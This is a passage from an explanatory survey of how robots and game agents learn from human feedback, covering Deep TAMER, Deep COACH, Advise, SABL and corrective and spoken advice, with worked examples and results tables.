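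Two consecutive screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from one person's presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. It learned from screens recorded during random play, with no trainer involved, and reduced each pair to 100 numbers. Only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units, had to learn from people. For each press h and each recent moment (s, a), the network tries to reduce

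loss = weight × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where the weight is the estimated probability that the trainer meant that moment. The original TAMER blended the recent moments together and compared their combined prediction with the press, while Deep TAMER corrects each moment separately.

The other addition is a replay buffer, which stores every press and the moments it might refer to. The trainers pressed a button about once every 25 steps, but the network also took a fresh sample from the buffer every ten steps, so it learned from the same press many times.

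Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the agents scored higher than their trainers after seven minutes and higher than a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER, with its weighted sum, learned nothing useful from the same screens, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms given the same 15 minutes. Such algorithms still play Bowling badly after tens of millions of steps, probably because the game awards points too rarely.

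This supports the idea that people can judge better than they can perform, though two games of bowling are too few to measure a trainer's ability well. Bowling, the only game Warnell and colleagues tried, also suits the method unusually well, because each throw takes a few decisions and the trainer soon sees from the falling pins whether those decisions were right.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* did the same for COACH in Minecraft. Deep COACH also starts with an autoencoder and has a replay buffer, but the buffer stores windows of up to ten steps that end with feedback from the trainer. The policy may have changed since then, so the algorithm weights each old step by the probability the agent now gives to that action, divided by the probability it gave at the time.

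In experiments, ordinary COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and further feedback did not shift it. In the cup example, suppose the robot always takes its most probable route, as the agents in those experiments did so that trainers could follow their behaviour. If the long detour has a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, two "bad" presses at a learning rate of 0.3 are enough to change the robot's choice. If the long detour has reached 0.99, it takes about 230. This is because the slope term in the update is almost zero for an action that is nearly certain, so each press has almost no effect. Deep COACH adds a strong pull towards equal probabilities, known as entropy regularisation, so a few presses can still change the agent's choice.

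Two of the researchers acted as trainers and taught the Deep COACH agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, using fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER learned the first task about equally well, although it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change. On patrol it kept stopping, sometimes turned left and right in a loop, and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also forgot at times and cut across the middle of the room, but it nearly always corrected itself. Most of the trainers' early signals were punishments, whereas the volunteers in Knox and Stone's later analysis mostly gave praise. It is therefore hard to say how Deep COACH would do with an ordinary owner, whose praise might well keep it repeating the same behaviour.

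### Five million marks

In all these experiments, a single person trains each agent. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team gave up the live trainer to get much more feedback. Their agents acted in a simulated 3D house, where a person might ask an agent to fetch an object, arrange some fruit or say what colour something was. The agents first learned by imitating recordings of people doing such tasks for each other.

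Raters then watched recordings of five-minute sessions and clicked on moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. For instance, when the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, they marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session.

Each mark is binary feedback, but Abramson and colleagues treated it as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A positive mark between an earlier time t and a later time t′ means that the rater prefers how things stand at t′. A network learns a utility, U, a score for the session so far, such that

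P(t′ preferred to t) = σ(U(t′) − U(t))

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A negative mark reverses the preference. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a whole session, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that picks up the roll, drops it and picks it up again should gain, lose and gain the same amount, so repeating the loop should add no reward. This helps prevent the loops that agents get stuck in when they are rewarded for every good step. It doesn't fully prevent them, because the network scores the whole history and the utility may not return to exactly its earlier value.

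The agents then practised in replays of recorded sessions, where they received the original person's instructions but chose their own actions. When people gave them new instructions live, the trained agents succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human rate in the same role, and did significantly better than agents trained only by imitation. On a task of placing one object next to another, the reward model roughly doubled the success rate. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six such tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with real people, who phrase instructions in more ways than a scripted reward can cover.

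Abramson and colleagues also repeated the cycle for one request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 sessions, trained a reward model and an agent, then collected another 66,000 with the new agent and trained again. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people did on a set of tower-building tests. The gains for answering questions were smaller than those for moving and handling objects.

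Like TAMER, learning from marked moments relies on the rater's foresight. If raters mark only what looks like progress at the time, the agent may avoid a step that looks like a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a robot that has to put down a cup to open a door could learn to stand in front of the door, still holding the cup. These agents also needed far more feedback. About 1,000 signals were enough to train one agent to play Bowling, while raters had to go through about 30,000 hours of recordings for these agents, although they learned a far wider range of tasks.

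### Scores that drift

Recent research has mostly tried to get more out of a short session with a trainer. Deep TAMER chose between four moves in Bowling by predicting the trainer's feedback for each and comparing the predictions. That doesn't work for a steering angle, which has infinitely many possible values. *CREW* (2024) added an actor network that learns to produce actions the feedback model rates highly, and had 50 volunteers guide agents this way for 30 minutes each. *GUIDE* (2024) had 50 people with no training give a continuous score for ten minutes instead of occasionally pressing a button. GUIDE adds this score to a reward for completing the task and also trains a model to predict the score, so the agent can continue learning after the person leaves.

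In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that the same person in those recordings often gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different times, a problem familiar from COACH. They attribute this to trainers rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. Their plots of similar clips with different scores fit this explanation, but careless scoring would produce much the same plots.

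Suppose the owner gives the long detour 0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the eighth. A model trained to predict her score will predict something in between, which matches neither judgement. Ji and Chen instead compare only clips from the same five seconds, during which her standard has little time to change. Ten scored clips give 45 pairs, and the method treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model then learns from the pairs which behaviour people prefer. If each score is roughly the quality of the action minus what the trainer currently expects, the expectation cancels out of the comparison. The method can therefore use the kind of feedback COACH assumes and still produce a lasting reward model, as TAMER does.

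Ji and Chen tested this on feedback already recorded in three simulated games. With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, comparisons beat GUIDE's direct predictions in every game. With all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in a treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, and agents trained on the vote did best in all three games. In the treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek, these agents also did better than agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had written. Voting is less useful for a kitchen robot with one owner, whose preferences may differ from the average.

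Researchers still classify methods by the two original readings of feedback. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes evaluative methods as either learning a model of the trainer's reward or treating feedback as an advantage. It reports promising results from combining either approach with corrections, which lets the trainer label a poor moment "bad" to keep it out of the robot's training data. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the reward, and COACH as one that guides the policy gradient. He considers feedback that depends on the agent's current ability closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

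On real robots, some researchers now ask much less of the trainer than Knox and Stone did. *USER* (2026) describes a system for robots that learn while they work, and covers five handling tasks. In the tasks that use human rewards, an operator gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. She doesn't need to foresee where a movement will lead, because the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which movements led to success. On a peg-insertion task, a trained reward model did about as well as the operators' labels, which would let a robot keep practising with nobody watching.

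## What can an agent learn from feedback that is wrong, late or missing?

The robot's owner will sometimes press the wrong button, press half a second late, or not press at all because she is looking at her phone while the robot rolls through the puddle. The convergence proofs for COACH assume that none of this happens. With a real person, the agent has to work out how reliable a press is, which action it refers to, and what the lack of a press means.

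### Outvoting a mistake

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action just taken. It assumes that the trainer knows the correct action but that her label is correct only with probability C, called her consistency.

Suppose the owner has labelled the short detour "right" R times and "wrong" W times. If the detour is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C. If it is bad, the two probabilities swap:

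P(labels | good) ∝ C^R × (1 − C)^W

P(labels | bad) ∝ (1 − C)^R × C^W

If good and bad were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides the first expression by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel and only the lead, D = R − W, remains:

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

At C = 0.8, the detour is 80% likely to be good if "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by one, 94% likely if they lead by two and 98% likely if they lead by three. Three "rights" and one "wrong" therefore count the same as two "rights".

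Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a reward, and multiplies that algorithm's probabilities by the ones it gets from the labels. Suppose the robot's own experience gives the wet floor a probability of 0.5, the long detour 0.3 and the short detour 0.2. The owner's labels give these routes leads of −1, 0 and +2, so at C = 0.8 their probabilities of being good are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.94. The products are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.19. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43, so the robot now prefers the short detour. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that only one action is right in each state, so a "right" for one route counts against the others. With the same labels and experience, that version gives the short detour a probability of 0.88.

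The formula also shows what noise costs. The lead of a good action grows by 2C − 1 per label on average, so reaching a lead of k takes k / (2C − 1) labels. To be 95% sure that a good action is good, the agent needs:

| Consistency, C | Lead needed | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 150 |

When C is just above 0.5, halving its margin over 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. People can be much more accurate when the task is easy. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people teach a cartoon dog which way to run. They estimated that 8.5% of the volunteers' presses were wrong, compared with 3.4% for one group of paid online workers. At those error rates, a lead of one or two labels is enough.

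These figures are for one action in one state, though. Griffith and colleagues used a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, and labelling a single action in each state to this standard would take about 167,000 labels at C = 0.8. An agent in a task of that size also needs a reward to learn from, or a way to apply a label to similar states.

Wrong feedback harms learning more when the agent acts on each piece separately than when it combines them. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) tested agents that followed a simulated trainer's advice with a fixed probability. When the advice was correct 95% of the time (C = 0.95), the agents learned about as well as with perfect advice, but at C = 0.8 they did about as well as agents with no trainer.

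### Advise against its rivals

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, using a simulated trainer so they could set its error rate. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with cars and water. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn a label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the game's reward. Action biasing adds a bonus to the labelled action only when the agent is choosing, without changing the reward. In control sharing, the agent sometimes takes the action with the best feedback and otherwise makes its own choice.

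In the ideal case, the trainer labelled every action correctly. In the moderate case, it labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. A score of 0 means the agent collected no more reward over 300 episodes than it would have without a trainer, and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
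| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise clearly did best with perfect labels and in the moderate Frogger test, but it did worse than action biasing in the moderate Pac-Man test. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the labels too much influence, and that the extra push towards the goal happened to help in Pac-Man.

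The moderate comparison somewhat favors Advise, because the researchers gave it the trainer's true consistency and tuned the other methods on perfect feedback. But needing to be tuned is a weakness of those methods. In Pac-Man, counting each label as 1,000 points helped action biasing when 80% of labels were right, but made it far worse than learning without a trainer when only 55% were right. In the larger version of Frogger, the other three methods had almost no effect with the settings chosen for the small version, while Advise still helped. Its one setting describes the trainer's consistency, so it doesn't have to change with the size of the game.

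Advise's estimate of the trainer's consistency can be wrong too. When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate to 0.55 for a trainer whose true consistency, C, was 0.8, Advise learned about as slowly as an agent with no feedback. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They warn that an overestimate can still lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, because a single wrong label then goes uncorrected.

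The worst misjudgement is to trust a trainer who is usually wrong. If her true consistency, C, is 0.2 and the agent assumes 0.8, more labels tend to make the agent more confident of the wrong answer. An agent that knows C can learn from any trainer unless C is 0.5, because the formula reverses the labels of a trainer who is usually wrong. A trainer with C = 0.2 is then as useful as one with C = 0.8.

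### Learning whom to trust

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) let the agent estimate C while it learns, building on *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021). Their algorithm uses its current reliability estimate for each trainer to work out which actions are probably right, then uses that result to update the reliability estimates, and repeats. The agent's own experience of the task supplies a starting point, so a trainer who keeps contradicting that experience loses influence.

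In Pac-Man with simulated trainers, agents that assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that estimated C did well throughout, though agents given the true value did best. The same algorithm can reduce the number of labels it needs by asking only about actions it is unsure of. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, asking this way kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the healthy range for 89% of the training period, compared with 80% when the agent asked about random actions and 61% with no trainer.

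All of this assumes that each label is independent and that mistakes are random. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, points out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the owner mistakes a shiny patch of wet floor for polish and presses "good" ten times as the robot crosses it. At C = 0.8, Advise calculates the odds that crossing is good as 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. But the ten presses repeat a single judgement, so the odds should be nearer four to one.

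A robot can only catch a mistake like this by comparing the labels with something else. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) uses the reward at the end of each episode. Its algorithm, REPaIR, records the highest total reward that has followed each combination of action and label, and scales it from 0 (the lowest on record) to 1 (the highest). The algorithm's trust in a "good" label equals this number, and its trust in a "bad" label equals 1 minus the number. It keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest. If the owner presses "bad" for a route that has led to the robot's best delivery yet, the trust is 0 and the label becomes "good".

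Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated sorting task in which the feedback was always correct in some states and always incorrect in others. They added REPaIR to the Advise rule with C fixed at 0.8, and compared it with the plain rule at ten different settings of C. When only 40% of states had correct feedback, the version with REPaIR beat all ten. With perfect feedback, it beat six and lost to three. REPaIR also lowered the performance of two TAMER-based methods at half or more of their settings when the feedback was perfect.

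They also tested REPaIR on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup. The trainer was an object-detection program that made a systematic error: it failed to detect the cup when the gripper blocked the camera. The arm did slightly better with REPaIR, but with only five runs, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The method also needs a correct reward, and the owner of a kitchen robot may be pressing buttons precisely because she doesn't have one.

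### When no state comes twice

Advise counts labels separately for every state, which is no help to a robot whose camera never produces the same image twice. Deep Policy Shaping, which Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, describe, replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates y, the probability that an action is right. The network learns by minimising

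loss for "good" = −log[yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)]

loss for "bad" = −log[y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C]

If the network is certain that an action is right and receives a "bad" label, an ordinary loss would be infinite. The loss here is −log(1 − C), about 1.6 at C = 0.8, so one contrary label can't undo everything the network has learned from similar states.

Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated two-joint arm with a simulated trainer. They averaged the results over 100 random settings of the algorithm because few people could tune it on real human feedback. With perfect labels, the arm collected 16% more reward during training than one with no trainer. With 75% of labels correct, the gain was about 4%, which was not statistically significant. With 60% correct, the gain disappeared, while a TAMER-based method did 6% worse than no trainer. Wei and colleagues flipped labels at random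 and always set C, the algorithm's assumed rate of correct labels, to the true rate. They had not yet tested what happens when C is wrong.

Other methods remove suspect labels before the policy learns from them. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning on three tasks with up to 40% of the feedback wrong. More recent work on automated judges replaces the single consistency value with two error rates, one for successes and one for failures, because a judge may pass failures more often than it fails successes. Suppose a program that checks whether a computer task is finished passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the agent can subtract 0.2 from each verdict and divide by 0.7. Successes then average 1 and failures 0, as they would with a perfect judge, although individual verdicts are noisier. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous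 Evaluation* (2026) applies similar corrections to agents that operate a computer, with a vision model as the judge. People who praise too readily also err more often on failures than on successes, but their error rates are harder to measure.

It is also unclear how well robustness to randomly flipped feedback carries over to feedback from people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 with people other than themselves. In the paper's own test, agents trained on ratings from eight people did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings, which is mildly reassuring.

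### A press that arrives late

People press a button about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are reacting to, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. In that time, their TurtleBot made 6 to 24 more decisions. An algorithm that applied the feedback to the latest decision would nearly always label the wrong action.

TAMER divides the credit or blame for each press among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. Suppose every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, and the robot rolled onto the wet floor half a second before its owner pressed "bad". She may have been reacting to any moment in a 0.6-second stretch. The robot spent half of that stretch approaching the wet floor and half on it, so each gets half the blame. If she presses equally late on every trip, the dry floor before the puddle is wrongly blamed every time, and more presses make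 the error worse unless she praises the robot there on other occasions.

COACH applies feedback to the decision the TurtleBot made a fifth of a second earlier, about six decisions back, which allows for only the fastest reactions. If the trainer took 0.6 seconds to react, this fixed shift would fall 12 decisions short. The feedback also applies to earlier decisions, with its weight multiplied by 0.95 for each step back, so the decision she meant would still get 0.95¹², or 54%, of the weight given to the decision at the fixed shift. Many decisions she didn't mean would get some of the feedback too.

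Researchers still use time windows to handle late feedback. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a person press "good" or "bad" while watching replays of a simulated navigation task, and used a 600-millisecond window to assign each press to earlier states. Presses in quick succession add up, so the person can give stronger feedback by pressing repeatedly.

A window that assigns feedback only to past actions cannot handle a button press that comes early. Loftin and colleagues cite evidence that people also reward good actions before they happen, as an owner might say "good" when the robot starts to turn the right way. Advise does not address the timing of feedback, which Griffith and colleagues left to later work.

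The simplest remedy for late feedback is to slow the agent down. Cederborg and colleagues made Pac-Man stand still after every move so that people could judge the move, and the dog in Loftin and colleagues' study made one choice every two seconds. Even then, one of Loftin's participants complained that "my timing was off on the reward and punishment". A kitchen robot could pause at the edge of the puddle to wait for feedback, but a car couldn't stop like this.

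### No press at all

TAMER, COACH and Advise all learn nothing from silence. This is safe, but it wastes information if the trainer stays silent more often after mistakes than after correct actions, or the reverse. For example, dog trainers often give treats for success and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it probably made a mistake.

Loftin and colleagues built this into SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was incorrect, with probability μ₋. It follows that

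P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the robot takes the long detour and its owner doesn't press anything. The three routes were equally likely to be the one she wants, and ε is 0.05. What the silence means depends entirely on her habits:

| The owner's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance that she wants the long detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% |
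| Praises and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% |

Loftin and colleagues looked for these habits in 227 training sessions by volunteers. In 125 of them, the trainer responded to most correct actions and ignored most incorrect ones. Another 93 sessions were balanced, six relied mainly on punishment and three had little feedback. But the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, and in their first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise. Among paid online workers teaching the same cartoon dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and 14% relied on praise. An agent can therefore learn much more from some trainers' silence than from others'.

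The agent usually won't know which sort of trainer it has. I-SABL infers this from situations where explicit presses have already made the right action fairly clear. If the trainer tends to press after correct actions in those situations and not after incorrect ones, the algorithm begins to treat her silences elsewhere as mild criticism.

In a study with volunteers, I-SABL learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, and a version of SABL that ignored silence did so in 23%. In an earlier study, SABL succeeded in 53% of sessions, and two algorithms that average feedback as reward succeeded in 17% and 19%. But SABL ignored silence in that study too, so only the comparison with I-SABL is evidence for learning from silence. The second study also had a larger proportion of experienced dog trainers, whom the method suits best.

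In tests with simulated trainers in a larger grid world, wrong assumptions about a trainer's silence slowed or prevented learning. With a trainer that mostly praised, SABL needed about 65 steps to identify the goal if it was given the trainer's habit, and I-SABL needed 69. An agent that ignored silence needed 153. An agent that assumed the trainer mostly punished failed to learn the task in most runs, because it treated silence after a mistake as approval.

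Both algorithms also assume that a trainer's habits stay fixed. Most trainers' habits did stay fixed within a session, but one participant began by rewarding every correct response and later rewarded only some of them at random. This person's silence therefore indicated a mistake at first but meant little by the end. The fading praise described earlier has the same effect, and an agent that is slow to detect the change could unlearn a behaviour its trainer is satisfied with.

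Current research doesn't always model these habits. The simulated trainer in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) flips some labels by accident and skips others at random, so an agent can't learn anything from a missing label. Real people may skip labels for a reason, and the few users who press a chatbot's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may not be typical of the rest.

### Twenty-six people and a strict simulated trainer

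Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated trainer. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues used 26 volunteers as trainers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results came from the labels and not from the agent's behavior. On average, the volunteers gave no feedback 30% of the time.

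They first judged the videos without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. A learning agent then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, using the Advise rule with C set to 0.7. The scores are averages over those games on two boards.

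| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer, but people given no special instructions did clearly better. The simulated trainer followed one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as bad, even when the move was part of another winning strategy, while people approved of several good moves. The simulated trainer's error was systematic, so Advise couldn't detect it. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own tests by slightly penalising all but one of the equally good actions, so that only one was right. The comparison therefore shows only that people did better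 than a trainer limited to one strategy, and a simulated trainer that recognised every winning move might have beaten them.

Telling people that silence meant good lowered their scores to about the level of the simulated trainer. Their instructions were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which may have led them to reject moves that were good enough. Telling people that silence meant bad made almost no difference. The published margins of error are too narrow for judging small differences like this one, because the calculation treats the 30 learning runs from each person's labels as independent samples.

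Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent treated silence. Counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad", even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". The moves in the videos were much better than random, and an agent given "good" for every move learned faster than one given "bad" for every move. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the moves rather than people usually being content when they say nothing. An agent that already acts well most of the time can reasonably treat silence as mild approval, but for a beginner whose trainer only gives praise, silence is more likely to mean that it got something wrong.

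## How does a robot or game-playing agent learn from spoken advice and corrections?

TAMER, COACH and Advise can use a button press directly because it reaches the agent as a number. They cannot use a spoken instruction such as "slower than that, and go round the table on the left" until a program converts it into an action, a direction of change, a reward function, or a command for another program. Each type of conversion loses part of what the speaker meant, and each produces different errors.

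### An order that wears off

The simplest way to convert spoken advice is to treat a word as the name of an action. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) describe an agent that obeys such a word immediately and keeps obeying it for a while. They compare advice to a force that sets an object moving until friction stops it. The program implements friction as a counter, so after "right", the agent goes right for S steps and then returns to its ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The designer sets S by deciding how many seconds one piece of advice should last (they suggest two to eight) and multiplying by the number of steps the agent takes per second.

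The agent also stores the advised action for the state it was in when the person spoke, and for any state without advice that it passes through while still following the advice. Whenever it returns to one of these states, it repeats the stored action, even if its own experience of reward favours another. New advice replaces old advice for the same state, so the trainer can undo a mistake by speaking again.

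Krening and Feigh first tested this with a simulated trainer in a Minecraft-style game, where the agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. With S = 5, the agent needed only two words of advice ("down", then "right") to finish in ten steps, from the first episode onward. Without persistence, the trainer would have had to give advice ten times. With four pieces of advice, the agent took a safer route of 12 steps. It kept to that route even though the shorter one past the radiation earns slightly more reward. The owner of the tea-carrying robot would probably also want it to keep to the advised route.

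Persistence can also spread advice to places where it makes no sense. When the simulated trainer spoke at random on 20% of steps, agents with S = 5 began better than agents with S = 1 but ended worse. The advice "right" carried over to squares beside a wall, and the agents kept walking into the wall until the trainer happened to speak there. Krening and Feigh reasonably attribute this to the simulated trainer, since a person would notice the problem and speak up, but that requires someone to watch the agent.

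They then had 24 people, none of them machine learning experts, train this agent and another that applied the Advise rule to spoken praise and criticism. The advice-taking agent took less time to train, finished the task in fewer steps and collected more reward on average, and its trainers found it less frustrating. The researchers told people to use only "up", "down", "left" and "right" with this agent. Each word matched one action, and everyone saw the board from the same side. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a person faces a robot and her left is the robot's right.

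### More, less, a bit to the left

A robot's speed or steering angle can take any value, and its owner may not know the right one but can still tell when the robot is going too fast. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar built a method on this kind of judgement in 2015, according to *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019). They called it Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, or COACH. An unrelated method that treats feedback as an advantage is also abbreviated COACH, so calling this one "corrective COACH" avoids confusion.

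Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out the algorithm. The trainer's signal, h, is 1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction. The designer chooses e, the size of a full correction. The algorithm also keeps a prediction, H, of the correction this trainer tends to give, and uses its strength to scale each change. For a single state, the two updates are

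H ← H + β(h − H)

action ← action + |H| × h × e

where β is a learning rate. Suppose the robot carries the tea at 1 metre per second, with e = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The owner says "slower", H goes from 0 to −0.5, and the speed drops by 0.1. She says it again, H reaches −0.75, and the speed drops by another 0.15. If she now says "faster", H swings to 0.125 and the speed rises by only 0.025. Repeating a correction makes the steps larger, while reversing it makes them smaller, which suits a trainer who has just overshot the speed she wanted.

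The deep version, D-COACH, trains a neural network on camera images. It stores each corrected action (the original plus h × e) and reuses it as a training example. Ten people used the arrow keys to correct a simulated racing car and a small simulated road robot for 20 minutes each. This version didn't need the recorded demonstrations that an earlier D-COACH required before corrections could start, and it saved about 45% of the trainer's time on the car and over 80% on the robot. An experienced trainer also taught a real road robot to drive well from scratch in six minutes.

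*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains how stored corrections can become outdated. If the owner says "slower" at 1 metre per second, the robot stores 0.8 as the better speed. Suppose she then corrects it down to 0.5, which she likes. When the algorithm replays the old example, it raises the speed back towards 0.8, even though she had asked the robot to slow down. A variant called BD-COACH avoids this by learning to predict which correction she would give to the robot's current action.

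Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, let such a prediction model replace the trainer altogether. Their network learns from labels such as "more to the left". Given a state and a proposed action, it predicts a small change, φ, and the algorithm then applies the network again to the changed action:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

This continues until the changes become tiny or the algorithm reaches a set limit. The refined actions guide the agent in every second training episode, and it explores by itself in the others.

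With simulated trainers, 350 to 500 of these labels were enough to teach a four-legged robot to get around obstacles in simulation. Reaching the same performance with good-or-bad labels took almost ten times as many, and in a billiards game it took about five times as many. Schiavi and colleagues then labelled 500 actions themselves as "already optimal", "clockwise" or "counterclockwise", which took less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per label. The resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with a few minor scrapes.

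Advice like "a bit to the left" is only useful if the right action is close to the one the robot already chose. When a misaligned sensor cut the robot's success rate from 93% to 72%, 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a new building with doorways and narrow corridors, the robot had to change direction much more sharply. With adjustments of up to 180 degrees allowed, the learned corrections lowered its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program with the same freedom to adjust reached 93%, so good corrections existed, but the model hadn't learned them.

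The trainers in these experiments used keys or menus. A spoken "slower" would first have to be converted to −1, and it would still be unclear how much slower the trainer meant, or whether she meant this corner or the whole trip. Corrective COACH estimates the amount from her earlier corrections. Both methods apply a correction to the current state and to other states that the network represents similarly, even if she didn't mean it for those.

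### Working out what the speaker values

Suppose the owner says "I don't like you near the stove". She has revealed something about what she values without naming an action or a direction. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) try to infer the reward function behind remarks like this, while letting people phrase them however they like.

They assume that each feature of the task has a value, w, and that the reward for an action is the sum of the values of its features. A remark supplies a sentiment, ζ, which measures how positive it sounds, and a list of the features it concerns, f. The two are related by

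ζ = f · w + noise

which is a linear regression. With each remark, the algorithm adjusts w to explain the tone of everything the person has said so far. The difficulty lies in finding f, and Sumers and colleagues do it by sorting remarks into three forms:

- "Keep it up excellent" judges what the agent did, so f contains the features of everything it has just collected.
- "Top left would have been better" names an action, so f contains the features of the objects in that corner.
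- "I think Yellow is bad" describes a feature, so f contains yellow.

The experiment was a two-player online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a board and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher could see the values and typed messages to the learner afterwards. An object's colour determined whether it was worth collecting, and its shape determined how much it mattered. Each pair played ten rounds with different boards.

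If the teacher types "pink is good, but go for the squares", the program splits the message at the comma and treats the halves as separate remarks. "Pink is good" describes a feature, and an off-the-shelf sentiment tool, rescaled to run from −30 to 30, scores it at about +13. The regression assigns a value of about +12 to each of the three kinds of pink object.

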